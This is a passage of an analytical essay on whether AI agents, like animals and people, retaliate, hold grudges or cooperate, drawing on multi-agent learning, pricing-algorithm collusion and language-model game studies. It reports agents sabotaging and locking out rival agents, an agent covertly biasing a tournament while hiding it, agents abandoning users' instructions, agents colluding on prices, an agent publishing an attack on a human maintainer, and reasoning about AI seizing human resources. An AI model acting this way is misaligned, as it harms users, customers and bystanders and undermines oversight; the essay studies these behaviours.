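The sharing experiment with vampire bats shows only that they return help, so it isn't evidence that they object to unfairness or take revenge. Benozio's study of apes with selfish partners also adds little, because the apes gave up nothing by withholding food from them.

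No animal discussed here clearly meets all four conditions. Chimpanzees come closest on the first two and crows on the third, but none of these experiments isolates the fourth. To isolate it, researchers would need something like an animal version of Crockett's hidden punishment, in which an animal could give up food to harm a wrongdoer it would never meet again. So far, there is good evidence of resentment in the full sense only in humans.

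Reciprocity and simple retaliation are much more widespread, and the fish show that they don't require much intelligence. They also occur without a sense of fairness. Chimpanzees will ruin a thief's meal but accept an offer of two raisins out of ten. An AI could likewise retaliate against people who harmed it and not care whether it treated them fairly.

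## Whether artificial learners cooperate and punish without human examples

A language model that retaliates may have learned to from human writing, so it is a poor test of the claim that retaliation follows from repeated interaction. Programs trained without human text are a better test. They begin by acting at random and then repeat whatever earned the most points, much as cleaner fish learn which clients chase them. If such a program reciprocates, the cause must be the game or something its designers built in.

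### Why independent learners end in defection

Suppose two such programs, Ann and Ben, play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. They have no memory, and each cooperates with some probability. After every few hundred rounds, each program shifts its probability of cooperating a little in whichever direction has given it higher payoffs.

Both programs start with a 50% chance of cooperating. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, cooperating earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 on average, while defecting earns 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. Both programs therefore cooperate less. The table shows their chance of cooperating if it falls by ten percentage points at each step.

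| Chance that each cooperates | Average from cooperating | Average from defecting | What each program really averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.04 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.81 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.56 |
| 0% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Each program scores higher at every step by defecting than by cooperating, yet both programs' scores keep falling. Each treats the other's behaviour as fixed, although the other is learning too.

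Programs that remember past moves can learn to reciprocate, but memory alone doesn't make this likely. Early in training, the partner moves at random regardless of what the learner did last, so defecting scores highest in every situation. Once both programs mostly defect, one that tries cooperating scores 0 instead of 1, like a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, confirmed this with learners that remembered the previous round. In their version, each player scored −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, ordinary learners finished up averaging −1.98 a round, which is almost constant mutual defection.

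### Scarce apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied social dilemmas in simple video games. In *Gathering*, two agents collect apples worth one point each. They can also fire a beam, and two hits remove an agent from the game for a while. Firing itself earns no points. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less where apples were plentiful.

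This hostility involved neither resentment nor spite, because all an agent could gain by firing was the extra apples it collected while its rival was absent.

Greater ability did not reliably make the agents more cooperative. In *Gathering*, agents with larger neural networks fired at their rivals more often. In a second game, *Wolfpack*, two agents chase prey and earn more if both are nearby at the capture. There, larger networks led to more hunting together. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. A larger network makes the harder behaviour easier to learn, whether or not it is cooperative.

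Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were also less cooperative in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. The prospect of future interaction, which Axelrod called the "shadow of the future", favours cooperation when partners can respond to each other's moves, but valuing future rewards also makes it more attractive to remove a competitor.

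### Building in envy and guilt

Designers can also make fairness part of the reward. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave agents a dislike of inequality based on Fehr and Schmidt's model. Hughes and colleagues call the dislike of being behind "envy" and of being ahead "guilt". Groups of five agents played two games.

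- In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when other apples are close by, and never grow back in an area that the agents have stripped bare.
- In *Cleanup*, apples stop growing unless some agents leave the apple field to clear waste from the water supply.

In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50. Agents rewarded only for their own points failed to cooperate in either game.

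In Harvest, one envious agent among the five was enough to stop the others from taking too much. The strongest results came with an envy weight of 5. The formula divides this weight by the number of other players, four, so each apple of a rival's lead counted as a loss of 1.25. An agent with that weight has good reason to give up some reward to fine a rival who is well ahead, and the agents that got ahead were often the ones taking too many apples.

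Envy helped because its signal came quickly. The damage from overharvesting comes much later, so a learner has trouble connecting it with the apples someone takes now. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, the policing stopped working well.

The fines also destroyed much of what the group had gained. Guilt worked without fines in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly cleared waste. But it worked only if most of the group had it, since selfish agents could leave the cleaning to those with guilt.

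In another test, two agents collected apples in separate rooms, and one room had twice as many. Envious agents in the poorer room pressed a button that removed the other agent's remaining apples, although they gained none themselves. This is close to spite, because the richer agent had done nothing wrong.

These experiments show the effects of inequity aversion once agents have it, but not that agents would acquire it. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether inequity aversion could evolve in artificial learners.

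### Anticipating what the other will learn

Foerster and colleagues changed how the agents learn without changing their reward. An ordinary learner changes its strategy to earn more against its partner's current strategy, while an agent using their method, LOLA, changes its strategy to earn more after its partner's next learning step.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be Ann's and Ben's current strategies and V₁ Ann's expected total score. Ordinary learning adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA adjusts it to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change Ben is about to make to his strategy. Ann can influence that change because what Ben learns depends on how she treats him.

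Suppose Ann is 90 percentage points more likely to cooperate after Ben cooperates than after he defects. By cooperating now, Ben gives up at most 2 points (3 instead of 5). If another round is nearly certain, he gains at least 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points in that round. Ben's learning therefore moves him toward cooperation, which benefits Ann. Ordinary learning leaves this benefit out of Ann's updates because it treats Ben's strategy as fixed.

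Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of constant cooperation. Foerster and colleagues reported that LOLA agents played tit for tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 20.8% for ordinary learners. When a LOLA agent was paired with an ordinary learner, it did better than its partner, scoring −1.28 to the partner's −1.54, so an agent that anticipates its partner's learning can also take advantage of that partner.

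The method also worked in a game where agents collected red and blue coins. An agent earned one point for any coin it took, but its partner lost two points if the coin was the partner's colour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour.

These agents cooperated out of self-interest, but with a lot of help from their designers. Each could read its partner's exact strategy, and the method assumed the partner was an ordinary learner. When LOLA agents had to infer the strategy from the partner's moves, the share of coins they picked up that were their own colour fell to about 60%.

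### Pricing algorithms that answer a price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports what looks like punishment in much simpler learners. The study simulated two firms selling similar products, each with an algorithm that chose among 15 prices to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The algorithms' only input was both firms' prices from the previous period. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

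Both used *Q-learning*, which stores its estimates in a table. There are 15 × 15 = 225 combinations of previous prices and 15 prices to choose from, so the table has 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the future profit from choosing a given price in a given situation. In the main experiment, the algorithm updated the entry it had just used by taking 85% of the old estimate and 15% of a new one. The new estimate was the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best option in the situation that followed. The algorithms chose prices at random at first and experimented gradually less during training.

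Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, and in nearly all of them the two strategies eventually went 100,000 periods without changing. The algorithms' profits averaged 85% on a scale where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is what the firms would earn as a monopoly.

High prices could simply mean that the algorithms had not learned that undercutting is profitable. To test this, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period.

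1. The other algorithm cut its own price in the next period. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped by about 13%, to roughly 1.54.
2. The algorithm that had made the cut moved to just above its rival's new price. After a small cut, this meant going lower still.
3. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods.

The price cut reduced the long-run profit of the algorithm that made it by 3 to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. No pair learned to punish forever. If one had, random experiments during training would soon have set off a permanent price war.

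The algorithms needed both memory and foresight to keep prices high. Those with no memory charged nearly competitive prices. When the researchers gave future profit much less weight, the gain fell from 85% to 16%, and most of that 16% could be due to the limited choice of prices. The gain was also smaller with more competitors, at 64% for three firms and 56% for four.

### Retaliation without resentment

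The response to a price cut looks like retaliation, because the cut takes customers from the other firm and the response takes some of them back. But the algorithms responded in much the same way when both prices had moved at once, so they may have been reacting to unusual prices rather than to harm.

The response isn't resentment. A person forced to cut a price would be excused, as the experimenters forced the first algorithm to do, but the other algorithm's table contains only prices, so it can't take intentions into account. The table also doesn't record who the rival is, so the response isn't aimed at a particular rival. The algorithm responds only to the previous period's prices, and the price war lasts longer only because each pair of low prices leads to the next. Any profit lost in the war serves to bring about high prices later.

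Researchers now dispute even whether the algorithms punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and found the same fall and recovery in prices. They then switched off learning and tested the strategies the algorithms had learned. They conclude that this price response deters only a price cut that no profit-maximiser would choose, and that high prices persist because the algorithms never try the cuts that would be profitable.

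This is hard to reconcile with a calculation by Calvano and colleagues, who found that an algorithm using the best possible reply to its rival's final strategy would have earned only 0.2% more on average. The high prices are therefore better established than the explanation for them.

Other economists have raised similar doubts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between "genuine" collusion, sustained by rewards and punishments, and "spurious" collusion, in which the algorithms fail to find a profitable price cut. It cites Abada and Lambin, who attribute apparent collusion to insufficient experimentation. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes a study in which Q-learning algorithms that experimented enough did not collude. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), high prices can arise without any threat of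 punishment. If the collusion is spurious, it provides no evidence that learning from reward produces retaliation.

### Training against varied partners

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports cooperation between agents that had no built-in fairness and no special rule for anticipating a partner's learning. The researchers, most of them at Google, trained small neural networks to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, rewarding each agent only for its own score. Half of an agent's games were against another learner, and half were against fixed strategies that cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities after each possible outcome. The agent had to work out from its partner's moves which kind it was facing.

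The learners came to cooperate with one another. Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages.

1. Agents that trained against many fixed strategies learned to identify a partner's strategy and switch to the best reply during the game. Their weights didn't change while they played. They adjusted by using the record of earlier moves, much as a language model uses the text of a conversation.
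2. An agent that adjusts in this way is open to extortion. The researchers froze one and trained a newcomer against it. The newcomer learned to make cooperation pay for its victim while keeping a larger share of the points for itself.
3. The researchers then trained two extortioners against each other. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more within a game, and training strengthened this cooperation from game to game.

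The last stage is surprising because two of Press and Dyson's extortioners end up defecting against each other. But those extortioners follow fixed rules, while these agents still respond to pressure. Weis and colleagues credit the basic mechanism to Meulemans and colleagues (2025), whose design needed two separate groups of agents: simple, fast learners and slower ones that learned to shape them. In the new design, each agent both adjusts quickly within a game and learns slowly across games.

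Cooperation collapsed when the researchers removed the fixed strategies, and also when they told agents at the start which partner they faced. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to learn to adjust, so the partner can't exploit that learning and has no reason to start applying pressure. Real AI systems might also fail to cooperate if they can easily identify one another. Cooperation was also less stable with one of the two training methods, where some pairs of extortioners began to cooperate but later returned to defection.

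The experiment shows that agents can learn to cooperate without any concern for fairness in their reward. But such a concern could still be needed, because these agents cooperated only when doing so increased their own reward. They defected heavily against fixed strategies that didn't reciprocate, and the newcomer exploited a partner that could adapt but could not learn to resist. Guilt of the kind that Hughes and colleagues built into their agents would have given these agents a reason to hold back.

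### What designers supplied, and when punishment stopped

Memory and repeated meetings were not enough to produce reciprocity, since Foerster's ordinary learners had both and still defected. Among the agents that did learn it, LOLA agents also had a rule for anticipating their partner's learning, and Weis's agents had a suitable mixture of unidentified partners. Calvano's algorithms had hundreds of thousands of periods to experiment, and could raise prices in small steps instead of choosing between full cooperation and full defection. These experiments support the claim that agents can learn reciprocity from reward alone, but not that capable agents will arrive at it by themselves. Whether they do depends on how people set up the training.

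Most of the experiments can't show whether an agent would sacrifice reward for revenge, because a player who answers defection with defection loses nothing in that round. Agents in Harvest did give up some reward to fine others, but the fines also protected the apples. The clearest case of harm with no practical use was when agents pressed a button to remove a richer agent's apples, but the designers had built that motive into them.

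Agents could also keep habits they had learned from reward after those habits stopped being useful, at least for a while. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained algorithms new partners, the algorithms at first kept choosing prices that had worked with the old ones. Their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% but recovered quickly, and the algorithms settled down again in less than a tenth of the original training time.

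They recovered because they were still learning. A language model ordinarily stops learning this way after release, so a habit of punishing could last much longer, unless the model adjusted during the conversation as Weis's agents did during a game. Running a version of Crockett's hidden punishment experiment with trained agents would test this directly.

### Plans to train agents together

AI companies have a commercial reason to train agents in groups. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all advertised for specialists in multi-agent systems. Anthropic's research tool already divided questions among several copies of Claude, and it outperformed a single copy by 90.2% on an internal test. Its developers had written the copies' roles by hand. Epoch AI expects companies to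 replace such instructions with training, so that models learn for themselves how many helpers to create and how to share the work.

When copies of an AI work for one user and are rewarded for the group's result, they face no prisoner's dilemma, so this training need not teach them to reciprocate or punish. But an agent can get the group's reward while others do the work, which Hughes and colleagues call the "lazy agent problem". Developers who respond by scoring each agent separately may bring the dilemma back.

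Epoch AI also considers a later stage in which agents from different companies have competing interests. Developers would have to choose training partners for these agents carefully, because an agent trained mostly against partners that can't fight back could learn to exploit them.

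## How language-model agents treat those who obstruct or exploit them

Language models learn from text with many examples of human revenge, so they might hold grudges in games where programs that learned only from their own scores merely protected their points. Those programs had no human examples to copy.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) reports an early experiment in which models played short repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, cooperated until its partner defected once, and then would not cooperate again. A person who behaved this way would seem to bear a grudge, though a simple rule of permanent punishment would produce the same moves.

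Agents can defect without having been wronged. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten-round games played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. The agents tended toward defection near the end, which requires no grievance and fits the argument that players have less reason to cooperate when they know the game is about to end. Their cooperation also changed when the researchers multiplied every payoff by the same number, which doesn't alter the strategic problem. The language of the game, English or Vietnamese, sometimes mattered as much as which model was playing.

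### Remembering eighty rounds instead of two

To hold a grudge, a language-model agent needs a memory, and that memory is text. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how much of it agents could see, from none to the 80 most recent rounds of a game. They tested seven freely available models in four games, and each model played only with copies of itself. After each round there was a 99% chance of another, up to a limit of 500 rounds, and the agents knew this probability.

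In the study's trust game, each player earns 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 20. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds of memory | Cooperation with 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 92.7% | 7.3% |
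| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 50.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 99.8% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues found that cooperation declined with longer memory in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 90% or higher at every memory length from two rounds up. They cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people also cooperated less when they had a long record of past moves.

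Their explanation is that an agent with a two-round memory soon loses the record of a defection, while an agent with an 80-round memory still sees it and all the retaliation that followed, so it reads a long list of defections every time it chooses. When short-memory agents played long-memory agents, the long-memory agents cooperated less. With Llama-4-Scout in the trust game, the cooperation rate was 32.3% for the short-memory agent and 4.2% for the long-memory agent.

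The agents' written reasoning doesn't read like a grudge, although their behavior looks like one. Agents with long memories used words such as "betray" and "risk" about as often as those with short memories, but used words such as "trust" and "mutual" less often, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. Word counts are a crude measure, but individual passages give the same impression. In round 256 of a trust game, a Gemma agent noted that its partner kept defecting and that defecting too would secure 4 points a round. It concluded: "No change in strategy is warranted given the opponent's unwavering behavior."

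That conclusion was probably a mistake. Even if cooperating alone earned the agent nothing, an offer of peace would lose it 4 points once. If the offer restored cooperation for good, the agent would gain 6 points a round for another 99 rounds on average, or 594 in all. The offer is therefore worth making even with a one in a hundred chance of success. The agents lost points by refusing to forgive, apparently because they expected nothing better rather than because they wanted to hurt anyone.

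Liu and colleagues then kept the models' memory at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. In the trust game, cooperation rose from 9.5% to 84.0% for Gemma-3-12B, from 6.9% to 97.4% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 3.4% to 36.3% for GPT-OSS-20B. The memory was as long as before, so its content must have caused the earlier collapse in cooperation. Most of the collapse returned when half the rounds were real. Llama-4-Scout cooperated 11.6% of the time with 40 real rounds, compared with 87.9% with only two.

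Editing a text file can end hostility that would take a person years to get over. But the edited record was also false evidence that the partner was reliable, so even a purely calculating agent might have become more cooperative if it believed the record. The experiment shows that the agents' distrust was stored in the file, but not that it was anything more than a prediction of how the partner would behave.

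More deliberation often reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds of memory, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game when it had to answer without written reasoning, but in only 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned first. However, the content of the reasoning seems to matter. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about future rounds. All the examples came from the public goods game, but with 80 rounds of memory the model's cooperation in the trust game rose from 34.8% to 100%. Since 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Its partners cooperated too, so we don't know whether it could still resist an exploiter.

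### Apologies and compensation

A wrongdoer can also try to repair the damage. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied this with larger models from four companies. Each game paired two copies of the same model and went as follows.

1. The researchers told both agents how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone, for example that one had defected while the other cooperated.
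2. Each agent decided whether to apologise and wrote a short message. In one experiment, an agent that apologised could also compensate the other by taking over some of its penalty points.
3. Each agent saw what the other had decided and then chose to cooperate or defect.

For each model, the table covers the 60 games in the compensation experiment in which one agent had just exploited the other. The last two columns cover 30 of these games because the researchers analysed payments by only one of the two players.

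| Model | Exploited agent defected next | Exploiter paid compensation | Both cooperated after a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 60 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 of 60 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 of 60 | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 59 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 almost always forgave its exploiter, while Mistral Large 3 almost never did, even after an apology and a payment. Gemini's behaviour fits the theory that compensation makes an apology more convincing. The exploited agent defected in 18 of 22 games when its exploiter apologised without paying, but cooperated in all eight when the exploiter paid. The exploiters chose whether to pay, so Ufeoshi and colleagues don't claim that the payments caused the cooperation.

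Some of the defections may not have been retaliation. Several Claude agents proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defecting. In all 30 of the analysed games, exploited Mistral agents apologised although they had done nothing wrong, said they wanted to rebuild trust, recommended the defecting option and then chose it. This could be a clever form of retaliation or a misreading of the rules, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

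Agents also gave up nothing by retaliating, as is always true in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The game ended after that one choice, so the experiment doesn't show how long any ill will would have lasted. Every agent played a copy of itself, so we don't know how a Mistral agent would treat a GPT-5.5 agent.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In these games an agent can only cooperate or defect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had many more ways to hurt one another. Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, which ran on a machine they could all access. Each had to use a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

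Every model in the study quickly assumed that the others were obstructing its work on purpose. The agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own software as someone else's. Their methods became more aggressive as the conflict went on.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups.

- *Force.* One agent won by taking away the others' access.
- *Passivity.* All but one gave up and refused to escalate.
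- *Truce.* All three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- *No settlement.* They were still fighting when the time ran out.

Episodes with Mythos 5, one of the newest models in the study, ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all.

Truces became possible when the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They then often cleaned up their malicious code, left written apologies and asked a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". On Strawson's account, resentment should lift in the same way once it becomes clear that there was no ill will. But an agent with no feelings would also have had a reason to change course, because fighting a colleague over conflicting instructions is a waste of time, even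 if fighting an enemy may be worthwhile.

### How far a staged conflict generalises

Anthropic built this conflict into the experiment. No agent could finish its task while the others kept working, each had the access it needed to disable the others, and nobody was supervising. A company that gave its agents limited permissions and a shared manager would remove much of the opportunity for sabotage and some of the motive. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how often agents at work will sabotage each other. Anthropic says something it saw in real use inspired the test, but it gives no details.

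But the set-up can't explain why some models made peace far more often than others, since all of them faced the same conflict with the same powers. The agents' first reaction was to assume sabotage, although nothing in the instructions mentioned an enemy and each agent could have guessed that a colleague was working on the same machine. An agent that made the same mistake about a human administrator could treat routine maintenance as an attack.

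The truces may generalise less well than the fighting, because Mythos 5 was negotiating with copies of itself, which probably found the same proposals reasonable. Anthropic tested only its own models in this experiment, and three agents from different companies might find it harder to reach a truce.

### Missing a real deception, and acting alike

The agents on the shared machine saw hostility where there was none, but in another of Anthropic's experiments some models missed real deception. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted what the other scouts said, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made the right choice about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to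 62%.

The agent could only ignore the liar, not punish it, so the test doesn't measure revenge. But it does show that an agent may fail to retaliate simply because it hasn't noticed someone exploiting it. Courts and reputations help people with this, but Anthropic points out that agents have no equivalent yet.

Copies of one model also tend to do the same thing at the same time. In an early version of a programming experiment, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their separate copies of the project. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected in the same round, which badly reduced their scores. No agent had wronged another beforehand, but an observer who saw only the later rounds might easily mistake the defections for retaliation.

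The same likeness can also produce cooperation that harms others. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same wholesale price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Calvano's pricing algorithms reached high prices only after very long trial and error, whereas these agents could reason their way there. The agents also mentioned the threat of a price war before anyone had started one, so fear of retaliation may have helped sustain the arrangement without any actual retaliation.

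### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, a dispute outside the laboratory had a human target, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An account that appeared to belong to an AI agent submitted a minor speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request (Willison, 2026). Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* explains that the project's policy required human contributors.

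The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, which claimed that nothing was wrong with the code and that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors." The post also accused him of gatekeeping. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had searched his earlier contributions for material and used it to portray him as a selfish hypocrite.

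In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says he believes the agent wrote and published the post autonomously to try to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code. At the time, nobody had admitted to running it, and 404 Media called it an "alleged" AI agent, noting that people had recently posed as agents on a social network for AI systems.

The operator later came forward anonymously. According to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator said that the agent ran automatically on a schedule, used language models from several providers and had very little supervision. This account supports Shambaugh's view that no human wrote the attack, but the operator has an obvious interest in saying so. The use of several models also makes the behaviour hard to attribute to any one of them. Even with little supervision, the operator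 could have influenced the agent through standing instructions about its character. An instruction to stand up for itself, for example, could turn an ordinary rejection into a public quarrel.

### Retaliation with and without a purpose

The table applies the four conditions for resentment to these cases.

| | Perceived wrong | Particular target | Lasting attitude | Loss accepted in order to retaliate |
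|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with 80 rounds of memory | They react to defections, perhaps not to a wrong | Yes, in two-player games | Yes, while the record lasts | They lose points, but seem to expect no better |
| Exploited agents offered an apology | Possibly, though some misread the game | Yes | Not tested | No, defecting lowers their penalty |
| Agents sharing a machine | Yes, by mistake | Yes | For hours at most | No, sabotage served the task |
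| The matplotlib agent | Yes, according to its post | Yes, by name | Not shown | Not shown |

A language model can meet the first two conditions fairly easily. It can describe a wrong and name a culprit as fluently as a human writer, and it may act on that description. Evidence for the third depends on what the agent's record contains. The fourth is missing throughout, as it was in the animal experiments.

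Nearly all of this retaliation served a practical purpose. Defecting protected an exploited agent from a second loss, and sabotage kept a rival's program from replacing the agent's own. If Shambaugh's reading is right, the attack on him may also have been an attempt to get the code accepted. If it was retribution, as the Casualty Actuarial Society's article calls it, the agent should have been just as willing to publish when nothing could change the decision, but one post can't show whether it would have been. The clearest case of a language model harming someone in a way that defeated the model's own purpose is still the one in which researchers had artificially raised its anger.

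Researchers could test for a real grudge on Anthropic's shared machine by declaring one agent the winner and cancelling the other agents' tasks. If a losing agent then used its remaining access to damage the winner's program, it would not be doing so to finish its own task.

Harm that serves a task requires only an obstacle to set it off, however, and Shambaugh became one by applying a rule.

### Whether more capable models escalate less

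Newer Claude models settled their conflicts more often and sooner. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours, while dozens with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never ended. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of those two older models to repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

But greater ability also made the newer models more effective at fighting. The Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively, and in some episodes the winner later restored access and agreed to a truce. Such an episode can count toward the 98% even though one agent had already won by force. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily get along better, and can take forceful action more quickly. A lockout could have done serious damage if the machine had been running a hospital's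 records, even if an apology followed.

The other experiments don't show a simple trend with size or ability either. GPT-OSS-120B kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, where the smaller GPT-OSS model's cooperation collapsed, but both nearly stopped cooperating in the trust game when they had a long memory. Liu and colleagues found that whether a model kept cooperating depended on the game and the model, not simply on the model's size. In the apology study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were both advanced models, yet exploited agents defected in 2 of 60 games with one and 28 of 60 with the other. Differences in training may matter more than differences in ability.

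Agents that make peace can also act against the people they work for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a tournament to see which language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and warned itself not to be seen doing so. It won, and the others conceded gracefully. The agents ended the conflict without a human deciding it, and to do so, two of the three abandoned their users' instructions.

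## Whether cooperation among AI systems would include humans

The agents that settled their conflict with a programming tournament cooperated well with one another, but to the detriment of the people who had given them their tasks. The agents that matched prices cooperated at the expense of their customers. AI systems could become very good at cooperating and still exclude humans from that cooperation. Whether they did would depend partly on what humans could offer them and on what humans could do about bad treatment.

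### When helping humans stops paying

Suppose that an AI and a person can each help the other in every round. Helping costs the AI *c*, and the person's help is worth *b* to it. If both keep helping, the AI gains *b* − *c* a round, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in all, where *w* is the chance of another round. If the AI accepts help without returning it, it gains *b* once, and the person then stops helping. Returning the help is therefore better for the AI only if

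(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*,

which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. The table shows what happens as the person's help becomes less valuable, if the AI gives up 1 unit each time it helps.

| Value of the person's help to the AI | *w* must be above | Average number of rounds this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 1.05 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 1 or less | No value is enough | – |

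The condition also gets harder to meet as the AI's time becomes more valuable, because the AI gives up more by spending an hour helping. The person may still be very keen to continue, but that doesn't affect the AI's calculation.

The only sanction considered so far is that the person stops helping. People can also switch an AI off or dismantle it, which gives it another reason to treat them well, but only while they still have that power. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume considered what happens when one side has no such power. He imagined creatures living among us that could reason but were too weak ever to "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought that we would be bound by compassion to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us, and that they could own nothing we wanted to take.

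In Hume's example, humans are the stronger side. Next to a much more capable AI, they would be the weaker side and would have to rely on the AI having something like the compassion Hume expected of people. Judging by the cleaner fish that ate whatever they liked from a plate that didn't react, the AI would not learn that compassion from experience.

### Trade with a far more capable partner

The helping game assumes that each favour has a fixed size. In a market, the two sides can agree on a price. Trade can then benefit both, even if one is better at everything, because of what economists call *comparative advantage*.

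Suppose that in an hour an AI can either run 100 experiments or repair 10 machines, while a person can either run 1 experiment or repair 1 machine. The AI is better at both jobs. But the AI could run 10 experiments in the time it takes to repair one machine, while the person could run only 1 in the time they take. If the AI runs 5 experiments for the person in exchange for each repair, the AI comes out 5 experiments ahead and the person comes out 4 ahead.

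In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use this reasoning to argue that people could have something to sell for much longer than many expect. The more valuable an AI's time becomes, the more it loses by doing less valuable work itself.

However, the argument compares only trading with not trading, and a powerful AI might also be able to take the food, land and energy that a person needs. Suppose the resources that support the repairer for an hour could power computers that run 8 more experiments. Trading for one repair an hour saves the AI 5 experiments, but taking the repairer's resources gains it 8. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the feed and pasture.

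The AI's time also has to be scarce. If it can copy itself, it can give the repairs to the copy and carry on with its experiments. A repair then costs it only the hardware and electricity the copy uses, and as these get cheaper, the most it will pay a person for a repair also falls. Even without any attack, that pay could fall below what the person needs to live on.

People who owned land, power stations or shares could still live on the income from them, so in the long run their property might protect them better than their labour would. But this works only if the AI systems respect their property.

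### Why selection might favour loyalty among AIs

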